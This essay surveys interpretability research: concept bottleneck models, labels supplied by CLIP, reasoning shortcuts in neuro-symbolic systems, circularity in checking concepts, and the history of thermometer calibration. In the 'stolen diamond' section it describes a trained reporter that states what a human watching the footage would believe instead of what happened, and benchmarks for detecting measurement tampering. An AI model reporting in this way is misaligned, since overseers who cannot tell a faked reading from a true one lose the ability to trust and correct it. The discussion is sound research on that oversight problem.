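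Correct final answers are also weak evidence that the concepts have the right names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the named concepts with meaningless random mixtures of a network's activations. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, these mixtures did nearly as well as the same number of named concepts. Enough random mixtures preserve almost everything in the activations, just as you can usually work out three unknown numbers from three different weighted sums of them.

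### When another model supplies the labels

Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, but a bottleneck model trained without such labels can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts and still gives correct answers. Many recent bottleneck models therefore get their concept labels from another model, often CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

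*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's scores depend on what is visible. For each part, such as a beak or an arch, it compared pictures of a class with the part visible, the same class with the part not visible, and another class that lacks the part.

| Pictures | Part present | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Same-class pictures without the part scored higher |
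|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% of comparisons |
| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

For birds, the score didn't indicate whether the part was present, although it clearly separated the two classes. CLIP seems to respond to the kind of thing in the picture and to the parts that usually go with it. This can be correct in a sense, because a bird whose tail is behind a branch still has a tail. But a person who reads in an explanation that the model detected a tail will assume that one was visible.

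Schmalwasser and colleagues studied how such labels affect a model trained on them. They used artificial pictures of shapes, such as a red striped square, and knew every concept in each picture. They trained some models on labels from CLIP and two other vision models. For comparison, they trained one model on correct labels with 25% random noise, and another on correct labels for pictures that looked very different from the test pictures.

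| Source of the concept labels | Concepts match the training labels | Concepts are correct in the test | Model's final answers are correct | Answers are correct when the true rule is applied to the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on different-looking pictures | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
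| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The final answers were almost perfect in every case, because the second stage adapted to whatever the concept scores contained. The last column shows how well the scores work for someone who takes their names literally and applies the true rule for combining shape, colour and texture. With Grounding DINO's labels, the result was hardly better than guessing. The model's 85% concept accuracy is probably misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and Grounding DINO often failed to detect the ones that were present.

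Random noise did little harm, because random mistakes tend to cancel out during training. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when labelling mistakes leave a concept intact, assuming that the model computes its concept scores from weighted sums of fixed activations. For each unit *j*, the average over all pictures of

(supplied label − correct label) × activation of unit *j*

must be zero. Suppose a labelling model reports a boat wherever there is water. The first factor is then 1 for every picture of water without a boat, and a unit that responds to water is active on exactly these pictures. The average is positive, so training gives that unit too much weight, and the concept named "boat" becomes partly a concept of water.

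One remedy is to add a few labels from people. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' labels for a small part of the data and estimates the rest from how close each picture is to the labelled ones in a vision model's embedding space. Even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data, the concepts learned this way were more accurate than those learned from a model's labels alone.

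The labels researchers use for testing also matter. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) reduced leakage by penalising it during training, and they report a better balance of accuracy and leakage than earlier methods. But they took their reference labels for the concepts in news photographs from CLIP's similarity scores, so a model could match those labels well and still share CLIP's mistakes about what a picture shows.

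### Tying a concept to a place in the picture

A label for a whole picture doesn't show which part of it justified the word. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier model that correctly predicted "leg" for a picture of a cat, although the background influenced the prediction most. They trained a new model, EA-CBM, on pictures in which people had also marked where each concept appears, and rewarded it for finding its evidence inside the marked region. They also covered up parts of the pictures and rewarded the model when covering a concept's own region lowered that concept's score more than covering another region did.

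To test the model, the researchers drew a 90-by-90-pixel window around the strongest evidence for each concept and checked whether it touched the marked region. On bird photographs it did so 98.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve earlier methods. On the other five collections with marked regions, the improvement ranged from 8.6 to 30.2 points. When the researchers left out all training on regions, the result for birds fell to 17.8%, but the accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed, so checking that accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

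The window also counts evidence close to the region, so the removal test is more informative. Covering a concept's own region lowered its score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the collection, while covering other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. The score therefore depended strongly on the concept's own region in some collections, but only slightly in at least one.

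Even a perfect result would not rule out every wrong name. "Belly", "yellow belly" and "pale feathers" can all apply to the same region of a bird, so knowing the region doesn't establish which property the model detects there. Marked regions also show only where something appears in the picture, so they don't help if the picture itself is misleading.

### The stolen diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and its reporter reads the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter by watching the footage and labelling the correct answers. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera.

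Training could produce a reporter that states the facts, or one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Label made from the footage | Reporter of facts | Reporter of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief took the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| The thief took it and faked the picture | No | Yes | No | Yes |

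If the training examples include only the first two situations, both reporters match every label. Adding examples of the third makes things worse, because their labels are false and training penalises the reporter of facts. These labelling mistakes are as systematic as Grounding DINO's, since the label is wrong exactly when the picture is a fake. They won't cancel out if the predictor's activations distinguish fake pictures from real ones.

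The predictor may well have the information the labels lack. Whether the diamond is in the vault affects what the cameras will show later, for example if somebody removes the screen, so keeping track of the diamond could help the predictor forecast the footage. The hard part is training a reporter to pass this information on.

A teacher could correct the wolf classifier by adding a picture of a husky on snow. In the theft case, she would need the correct label for a picture that fools her. She could stage some thefts herself and label them from what she knows. This would rule out a reporter that predicts what people believe from the footage, but not one that predicts what a better-informed person would believe. That reporter would still give the wrong answer about a theft that her extra checks also missed.

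Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, in the hope that imitating a person takes more computation than reading a fact directly from the predictor. But the predictor might represent the vault in such an unfamiliar way that translating its states into human terms would take more computation than imitating a person. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their objections don't show that ordinary training would usually produce the wrong reporter. The ImageNet models that were more accurate than their own labels give some reason for optimism, although nobody had arranged those pictures to deceive the annotators.

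*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) presents experiments on this problem with language models. Each example in its four text datasets comes with several measurements of whether something happened, such as sensor readings that indicate whether a diamond is still in a room. When all the measurements are positive, the task is to tell whether the event really happened or something interfered with the measurements.

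The methods being tested can use a large untrusted set of examples, some of which involve tampering, and a trusted set with reliable labels and no tampering. The researchers left tampering out of the trusted set because labelling it correctly would require a further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and they wanted methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled. Another reason was that it may be too hard to build convincing fakes while still understanding the situation well enough to know the truth.

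Disagreement among the measurements can be a clue to tampering, as when the camera shows a diamond but a scale under it reads zero. A thief who tampers with both instruments leaves no such clue. The methods in the 2023 experiments beat simple alternatives on most of the collections but were still far too unreliable to solve the problem. The researchers could measure this because they knew what had happened in each example. The owner of a real vault would have to go in and look, or rely on another instrument that the thief might also have fooled.

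## Concepts learned only from correct answers

A network can give the right answer every time and still have the wrong concepts, because different concepts can lead to the same answers. This is a practical problem, since correct answers are often much easier to collect than labels for concepts. A recording from a car already shows when the driver stopped, but somebody has to go through the pictures to mark every red light and pedestrian.

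### Reasoning shortcuts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. The network predicts which concepts from a list are present in a picture. Rules that people wrote in advance then turn these predictions into an answer, whereas a concept bottleneck model usually learns this second stage. Training corrects only the answer, so the network can predict any concepts from which the rules produce the correct answer.

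In the main example, a car has to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network labels every pedestrian "red light" and every red light "pedestrian", the car still stops exactly when it should.

To define this kind of error, let *g* be the true combination of concepts in a picture, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(*g*) be the combination the network reports. We can call α a remapping of the concepts. If β(*g*) is the answer the rules give for *g*, a remapping is a reasoning shortcut when α(*g*) differs from *g* for at least one combination and

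β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* that occurs in training.

The rules then give the same answer before and after the remapping on every training case, so the accuracy of the answers can't reveal the error. More pictures of the same combinations don't help either.

### Twenty-seven remappings

Suppose the training pictures include all four combinations of the two concepts, and the network always gives the same report for the same combination. The network has to report a clear road correctly, because any other report would make the car stop. The right answer for each of the other three combinations is "stop", and any of three reports leads to it. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings give perfect answers. One is the intended remapping, which leaves every combination as it is, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

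The number of possible remappings grows quickly with more concepts. If *M* combinations lead to the same answer, they multiply this number by *M*ᴹ. Suppose we add green lights as a concept, and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings.

Labelling the concepts reduces the number of possible remappings. Labels for one of the three "stop" combinations fix the report for that combination and leave 3 × 3 = 9 remappings. Labels for two combinations leave three, and labels for all three leave only the intended one. Labelling clear roads would not reduce the number, because the answers already fix the report for them. Labelling the combinations takes little work with two concepts, but one collection of real driving scenes has 21 concepts, which allow about two million combinations,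 although many of them will never occur.

Another solution is to compute each named concept only from its own true factor, which researchers call disentanglement. One part of the network might receive only the traffic light, and another only the area where pedestrians could be. Each part could output the correct answer, the opposite, always yes or always no, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 remappings. On a clear road both parts must output no, which rules out "the opposite" and "always yes" for both. When there is only a red light, the first part must output yes, because the second will output no. The same reasoning applies to a lone pedestrian, so only the intended remapping remains.

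This solution requires no concept labels, but it builds the desired division into the architecture. The input must already separate traffic lights from pedestrians, which is much of what the network was supposed to learn. For real street scenes, researchers often do this with an object detector, which can make mistakes.

The existence of 26 shortcuts doesn't show that training will find one. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested how often it does, using three kinds of system and two tasks. The tasks were to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of concepts. Among networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly, those without disentanglement learned a shortcut every time on the first task and 83 to 100% of the time on the second,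 while those with disentanglement never did. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also found far fewer shortcuts on handwritten digits when each output of the network corresponded to exactly one statement in the rules.

### An ambulance at a red light

A shortcut does no harm as long as people need only the answers and the rules stay the same. But suppose somebody puts the trained network into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The table shows the outputs of three networks that all gave perfect answers under the ordinary rule, and what the ambulance does in each case.

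| In front of the ambulance | Intended concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing: go | Nothing: go | Nothing: go |
| Red light | "Red light": go | "Pedestrian": stop | "Red light": go |
| Pedestrian | "Pedestrian": stop | "Red light": go | "Red light": go |
| Both | Both: stop | Both: stop | "Red light": go |

The new rule exposes the error because it treats red lights and pedestrians differently. Even in ordinary driving, the last two networks would have given wrong explanations, naming a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian.

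The emergency rule is also useful in training. Suppose the system receives a separate signal for emergencies and has to give correct answers under both rules. It must now report a red light without a pedestrian correctly, because only that report leads to "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency. For each of the two combinations with a pedestrian, it can report either a pedestrian alone or both. This leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 remappings. All four are right about pedestrians, but three are sometimes wrong about red lights when a pedestrian is there, because the answer is then "stop" under both rules, whatever the light. A third task whose answer depended only on the red light could remove these three, but its answers would amount to labels for red lights.

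### When correct answers are enough

In some tasks, correct answers are enough to determine the concepts without any labels, but not in all. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are 10 ordered ways to write 9 as the sum of two digits and 6 ways to write 5, so 60 assignments of values to the four digit shapes give correct answers. For example, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

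Adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only the correct assignment of values to shapes, without anyone labelling a digit. The first sum contains the same shape twice, so that shape must be worth 5. The value of 4 then follows from 4 + 5, the value of 3 from 5 + 3, and the value of 2 from 3 + 2.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and cases. The original two sums have no digit in common, so 4 and 5 can swap values without affecting the other sum. The two new sums connect the digits and break the symmetry. In the driving example, the symmetry is in the rule itself, so adding more pictures couldn't break it.

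Having to give the product of each pair as well as the sum also helps. For the original two pairs, it leaves 4 of the 60 assignments. Marconato and colleagues write that only the correct one remains, but reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives 9 and 20. Their 2023 experiments used a small set of digit pairs and measured how well networks recognised the digits with the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most examples of each concept and raises few false alarms. On a scale from 0 to 100, networks trained only on sums scored about 0, those trained only on products 38 to 78, and those trained on both 98 to 100. However, somebody has to think of a suitable second task and collect the answers for it.

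### How well the other remedies work

Reconstruction is a remedy that needs no extra labels. A second network has to rebuild the picture from the reported concepts and separate information about style, such as handwriting. This is difficult if the first network gives the same report for a red light and a pedestrian, so training discourages merged concepts. If every combination must get a different report, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 27 remappings remain, including the one that swaps the two names. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes a network that rebuilt its input despite having the wrong concepts. Reconstruction also requires training the second network, and real street scenes are much harder to rebuild than digits.

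In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used prototypes, which need as few as one labelled example per concept. Their network turns each picture into a point in a space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new picture lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. The unlabelled pictures therefore have to satisfy the rules and also lie near suitable examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept to choose among remappings that fit the answers equally well.

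The table compares three systems on a difficult version of the addition task, using F1 scores for the digits. The training set contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and in each pair both digits are even or both are odd. The networks read each digit separately, but this doesn't prevent shortcuts here because so many pairs are missing. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts, Semantic Loss penalises reports that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks work with degrees of truth.

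| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Reward for using all digits equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for two of the ten digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| Prototypes, one labelled example per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The last row comes from Andolfi and Giunchiglia, whose own systems scored 4 or 5 without a remedy. The other rows come from the 2023 study, whose systems scored 85 to 99 on the sums without a remedy, although they recognised almost no digits correctly.

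The prototypes seem to matter, not just the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead trained DeepProbLog's network beforehand on the labelled digits and more than 150 altered copies, it scored only 55. On a task with coloured shapes, though, this simpler method scored 91, close to the prototype method's 94. The prototype method depends on having an example of every concept. Its score on the coloured shapes fell to 65 when one concept had no example and to 42 when two had none, compared with 25 for DeepProbLog alone.

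Prototypes work only if pictures of the same concept end up close together, which is much easier with digits than with traffic. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures of real driving scenes for all 21 concepts, and the score rose only from 8 to 16.

Marconato and colleagues had tried full concept labels on the same driving scenes in 2023, in a different set-up whose scores aren't directly comparable. Adding the labels raised DeepProbLog's score on the concepts from 39.4 to 60.5, but slightly lowered its score on what the car should do, from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the concepts that permit a left turn as absent when they were present.

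All these remedies assume that the rules are correct. If a system also learns its rules, as concept bottleneck models do, mistakes in the concepts and the rules can cancel out. For example, a network could output "red light" whenever there is none and learn a rule that reverses this output. Marconato and colleagues add that concept labels can make such a system's concepts accurate without leading it to learn the right rules.

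### Finding out afterwards

Researchers can look for shortcuts without concept labels by training several networks on the same answers and comparing the concepts they predict. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another classifies red lights as pedestrians, the correct answers evidently aren't enough to distinguish the two concepts. One method, called bears, trains its networks to differ as much as possible while still giving correct answers, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. This shows people which concepts to distrust and which pictures are most worth labelling. Agreement is weaker evidence that the networks have avoided shortcuts, since they may all have learned the same one.

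A researcher can let a network learn its own concepts and then use a few labelled pictures to match them to names after training. This works if the network has only exchanged the names. If it reports "8" for every 4 and "4" for every 8, she can correct it by swapping the two labels. She can repair the swapped network in the driving example the same way. Four more of the 27 remappings still give each combination its own report, but they scramble whole combinations, for example by reporting a red light alone as "both" and both as "red light". To undo this, she would need a table that translates entire reports.

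The other 21 remappings merge at least two combinations, and no renaming can separate them. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for a red light, a pedestrian or both. The researcher can discover this from labelled pictures, but whichever name she chooses, the output will be the same in all three situations. In an emergency, the ambulance will stop at every red light if she chooses "pedestrian", and will drive on when there are pedestrians if she keeps "red light".

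She could accurately name the merged concept "reason to stop". On the selection-based theory of reference, the concept may even be about reasons to stop, since training preserved it for making the car stop at the right times. But the emergency rule needs a concept of pedestrians, which naming the merged concept doesn't provide. If the network's earlier layers still distinguish pedestrians from red lights, she could train a probe on labelled pictures to recover the difference. She would then be teaching the system a new concept from labels rather than naming one it had learned from the answers.

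## The argument that every check of a concept is circular

A researcher who trains a probe to tell pedestrians from red lights needs labelled pictures, and whoever labels them must already be able to tell the two apart. A sceptic can generalise this into an argument that no test ever compares a model's concept with the world. Suppose someone wants to check whether a state in a network represents a category C, such as dogs.

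1. To check whether the state represents C, she needs cases that somebody or something has sorted into C and not-C.
2. Sorting the cases requires a standard, such as a person, an instrument or another model.
3. Every standard applies a concept that somebody or something already has.
4. If the state agrees with the standard, this shows only that two classifications match.
5. It therefore doesn't show that either classification matches the world.

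The argument is about how anyone could find out what a state refers to, not about what makes it refer.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Even a researcher who uses no labels, and only looks through the pictures that most activate a feature, sorts them as she looks. Instruments are weak candidates for exceptions to the third premise. A scale under a diamond has no concepts, but somebody chose to build a device that responds to weight, marked its dial, and decided that a reading of zero means the diamond is gone. Perception looks like a better candidate.

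### Does perception supply a neutral standard?

In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that when a dog affects a person's eyes, she simply receives the fact that a dog is there. He called this idea the Myth of the Given. The philosophers he criticised wanted perception to provide knowledge that depends on no other knowledge and can support everything else we believe.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars presents a choice between two accounts of what a person senses. On the first, she senses a particular item, such as a brown patch. Sensing it is not yet knowledge, because a patch is neither true nor false and doesn't support one claim over another. On the second, she senses a fact, such as the fact that the patch is brown. A fact can support other claims, but to recognise it she has to classify the patch as brown, and she had to learn how to do that. Similarly,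 an annotator has to judge that a photograph shows a fox before anything contradicts the label "dog", because the light from the photograph can't contradict a label.

Sellars illustrates how much a person has to learn with a story about John, who sells neckties in a shop with new electric lighting. John calls a tie green, and a friend takes him outside, where he sees that it is blue. He learns to say that such a tie "looks green" indoors. Sellars argues that this report is no more basic than "is green", although it commits John to less. John can't make it until he understands what it is for something to be green, which includes knowing in what light to check.

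If this is right, the third premise holds for perception too, but that isn't enough to establish the sceptic's conclusion. An annotator has to apply a concept, but she doesn't control the result. If somebody replaces the dog with a fox, the light that reaches her eyes changes, and her answer usually changes too, so her classification depends on the animal as well as on her training.

Sellars accepted this. He held that a report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker responds reliably to green things and knows that she does. He also thought that science is rational because scientists can question and correct any of its claims, though not all of them at once. On his view, science doesn't need a foundation that nobody can question.

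The argument therefore shows only that agreement never *proves* a match with the world. Agreement can still be evidence, and its strength depends on why the two classifications agree. They may agree because both respond to dogs or because both contain the same mistake.

### Lists, judges and copies

In practice, the circularity takes three forms, which need different remedies.

A test with a fixed list of concepts, such as Network Dissection or a set of probes, can find only what is on the list. Chalmers (2025) adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that training a probe requires knowing the correct answer in each training case, which is easy for the positions of pieces in Othello but much harder in realistic settings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have done little to identify concepts that matter to a model's computation but don't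 fit human categories.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can look at them, weigh them and pick them up without noticing a difference, but a magnet reveals it. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a model tracks a text's sentiment separately from its topic without cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. The remedy for a short list of tests may therefore be to add a new kind of test as well as more of the existing kinds.

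A judge that evaluates concept names may make the same errors as whoever chose them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses this risk for Atlas, a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model. The words in a group may occur together because of how people use vocabulary, without having any meaning in common. The naming model can still produce a fluent name for the group, and a second model given the same words may approve it, even if no person would recognise the supposed concept. The researchers therefore also checked whether someone could recover a common meaning from the words associated with a concept, and whether the model's name captured that meaning at least as well as names that people wrote independently.

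People also make mistakes when they judge concepts. *Causality is Key* warns that they tend to project human concepts onto unfamiliar structure, as they have done when naming arbitrary clusters of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes found a pattern even in randomly drawn sentences. People are still useful as judges because their mistakes often differ from a model's, but how useful depends on their task. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, they can, among other things, rate a finished description or write the correct labels themselves. Someone who has just read the description "dogs" will probably look for dogs, so people give more independent evidence if they write labels before seeing the model's description. The survey also reports that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related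 research on language.

The overlap is greatest when one copy of a model writes a description and another grades it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Chalmers notes that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but that Claude itself did the interpreting. For instance, the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge can also respond to other bridges. If Claude mistook a picture of one for the Golden Gate Bridge, its check would have confirmed the name.

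A copy of the model that wrote a description may also share its private associations, such as Gemma's link between "lack" and short answers. A second copy of Gemma might read the description "lack", correctly predict which answers are short, and give the description a perfect score, even though the description would mislead a person. The same problem can arise when one model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. More careful grading by the same model doesn't help, because the test needs a reader without those associations.

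### What agreement is worth

Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a dog, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning each judge is equally likely to be wrong whether the other is right or wrong. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong about 1 ÷ 82 = 1.2% of the time.

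If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and they are wrong 10% of the time when they do.

| How the judges' errors are related | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half of each judge's errors are common to both | 85% | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Identical | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In general, if each judge is wrong in a share *e* of cases and both are wrong in a share *b*, the share of agreements that are wrong is

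*b* ÷ (1 − 2*e* + 2*b*).

The pair of judges with the highest agreement in the table is the least trustworthy, because the second judge always repeats the first and so adds no information. Choosing a pair by how often its judges agree would therefore select this one.

We also can't work out how often the judges are wrong from their rate of agreement alone. Two judges who agree 90% of the time may each be wrong 10% of the time and share half their errors, as in the table. But their errors could also be independent, with each judge wrong in about 5.3% of cases, and then about 0.3% of their agreements would be mistakes. Telling these possibilities apart requires correct answers for at least some cases, or a reason to think that the judges' errors have different causes.

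Adding more judges also helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, they are wrong in 0.14% of the cases on which they all agree. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%.

A DNA test of a hair from the animal would be a good second check on a photograph, because it doesn't depend on what the animal looks like. A second annotator or a model trained on annotators' labels would be a weaker check. Two checks can also fail on the same cases even if neither has influenced the other. Dark photographs are hard for both people and networks, so both will tend to make errors on the same ones, even if they learned from entirely different sources.

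### How scientists came to trust thermometers

Scientists faced a similar circle with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). This history is the best reply to the sceptic because scientists made progress without ever finding a standard that was beyond question.

NYU's lecture notes on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, set out the problem. We can't observe temperature directly, so we measure it by observing something else, such as the height of a column of mercury. To convert the height into a temperature, we need a law that connects them. But to test that law, we would have to know the temperatures already.

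The problem also arose in practice. Makers could mark any thermometer 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water and divide the space between into equal parts. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

Even the two fixed points took a long time to establish. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker used private standards "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in the NYU notes). *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, describes the difficulties with boiling water. When the Royal Society set up a committee on the subject in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air from it. The water then reached 112.2°C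 before boiling explosively. Steam from boiling water, at a specified pressure, turned out to be a more reliable fixed point than the water itself. Scientists could use unvalidated thermometers to find such problems, because if one instrument gives different readings in boiling water on different occasions, either the water or the instrument has changed.

De Luc also tried to find out which liquid gave correct readings between the fixed points. He mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, assuming that the mixture's temperature would be exactly halfway between them, or 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied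 that the mixture would be warmer than halfway, and René-Just Haüy's that it would be cooler. De Luc's test of his thermometers therefore depended on a theory of heat that nobody could test without a thermometer.

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which is easier to check than whether they give true temperatures. If a type does give true temperatures, its thermometers must at least agree. He therefore varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass or the density of the air inside, and compared the readings.

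| Thermometers compared | Range | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass | Up to 350°C on an air thermometer | 6.5°C |
| Air at two different densities | Up to about 340°C | 0.3°C |
| Air and another gas | Up to about 320°C | 3.0°C |

Mercury failed the test and air passed. Regnault reached this result without knowing any true temperature between or beyond the fixed points, and without a theory of heat. But he had to assume that a thing can have only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it.

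Regnault even used mercury thermometers in his air thermometers, to measure the temperature of the air in their thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there could hardly affect the final readings he compared. This matters because the procedure looks circular, given that his own results counted against mercury.

If two types of thermometer had each passed the test and yet disagreed with each other, it would not have shown which was right. According to the NYU notes, Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons stopped at about 340°C. Josiah Wedgwood had devised a scale for the far higher temperatures of pottery kilns, based on the shrinkage of clay. His critics' alternatives, which included timing how long a hot object took to cool, were no better established. In Chang's view, their main strength was that they agreed with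 one another.

Later measurements compared instruments that work in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of bismuth and copper, and all gave roughly −40°C. The three kinds of instrument have different sources of error, so their agreement was much closer to independent confirmation. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and his experiments with James Joule helped connect that definition to real gas thermometers.

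Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples finds a similar circle in measures of quality of life, and a similar way of dealing with it, so the approach isn't confined to physics.

### What carries over to probes

Researchers can apply Regnault's test to probes almost unchanged. They can train several probes for "dog", varying only things that shouldn't matter, such as the collection of photographs, the annotators or the probe's random starting weights, and then compare the results on new, unlabelled pictures. If one probe detects a dog in a picture of a sofa and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. The units whose names changed from one dataset to another, such as neuron 239 with its pool tables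 and horses, failed a similar test.

Epistemic iteration also has a counterpart in AI. ImageNet's labels contain many mistakes, but classifiers trained on those labels helped Guo find some of them, much as mercury helped in building an air thermometer.

Unlike the air in a thermometer, a probe learns to match its labels. If two groups of annotators follow the same mistaken definition, probes trained on their labels will agree on the mistake. Regnault's comparison had a milder version of this weakness, since it could not have detected an error common to air at all densities. Using a range of instruments, as Pouillet did, is therefore a better example for researchers to follow than using many similar probes.

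The principle of single value is also less secure for concepts. A cup of tea has one temperature, but there may be no single correct answer to whether an animal with one wolf parent and one dog parent is a dog. Two annotators who disagree about it may just be using the word "dog" differently, without either being mistaken.

Thermometers also largely agreed from the start about which of two things was hotter, and their readings largely matched what people felt, because the liquids all expanded as they got warmer, apart from oddities such as water near its freezing point. The dispute was mainly about the size of the degrees. With a feature that might track dogs or grass, the dispute is about which property it tracks at all. Consistency can't settle that, because a hundred probes may agree perfectly when all of them detect grass. Early thermometers had a comparable fault, since those that were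 open to the air also responded to atmospheric pressure. People could discover this because the pressure sometimes changes while the temperature doesn't, but a collection in which every dog stands on grass gives no similar way to separate the two.

Thermodynamics eventually explained why gas thermometers work as well as they do. No comparable theory explains what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, so researchers can't yet calculate how far a probe should depart from an ideal one and correct for the difference.

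### Interpreting the whole system at once

The sceptic considers one state at a time. A researcher could instead interpret all of a system's states together with everything the system does. Chalmers defends a version of this approach, which goes back to Donald Davidson and David Lewis.

In 1974, Lewis imagined having to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from only the physical facts about him. Davidson had set a similar task the year before but allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. In both cases, the interpreter looks for the combination of beliefs, desires and meanings that makes the best sense of everything at once, without starting from a list of labelled examples. One of Davidson's main rules, the principle of charity, is to interpret people as mostly right about their surroundings. If Karl says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past in the sunshine,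 the rule counts against taking the word to mean "It's raining".

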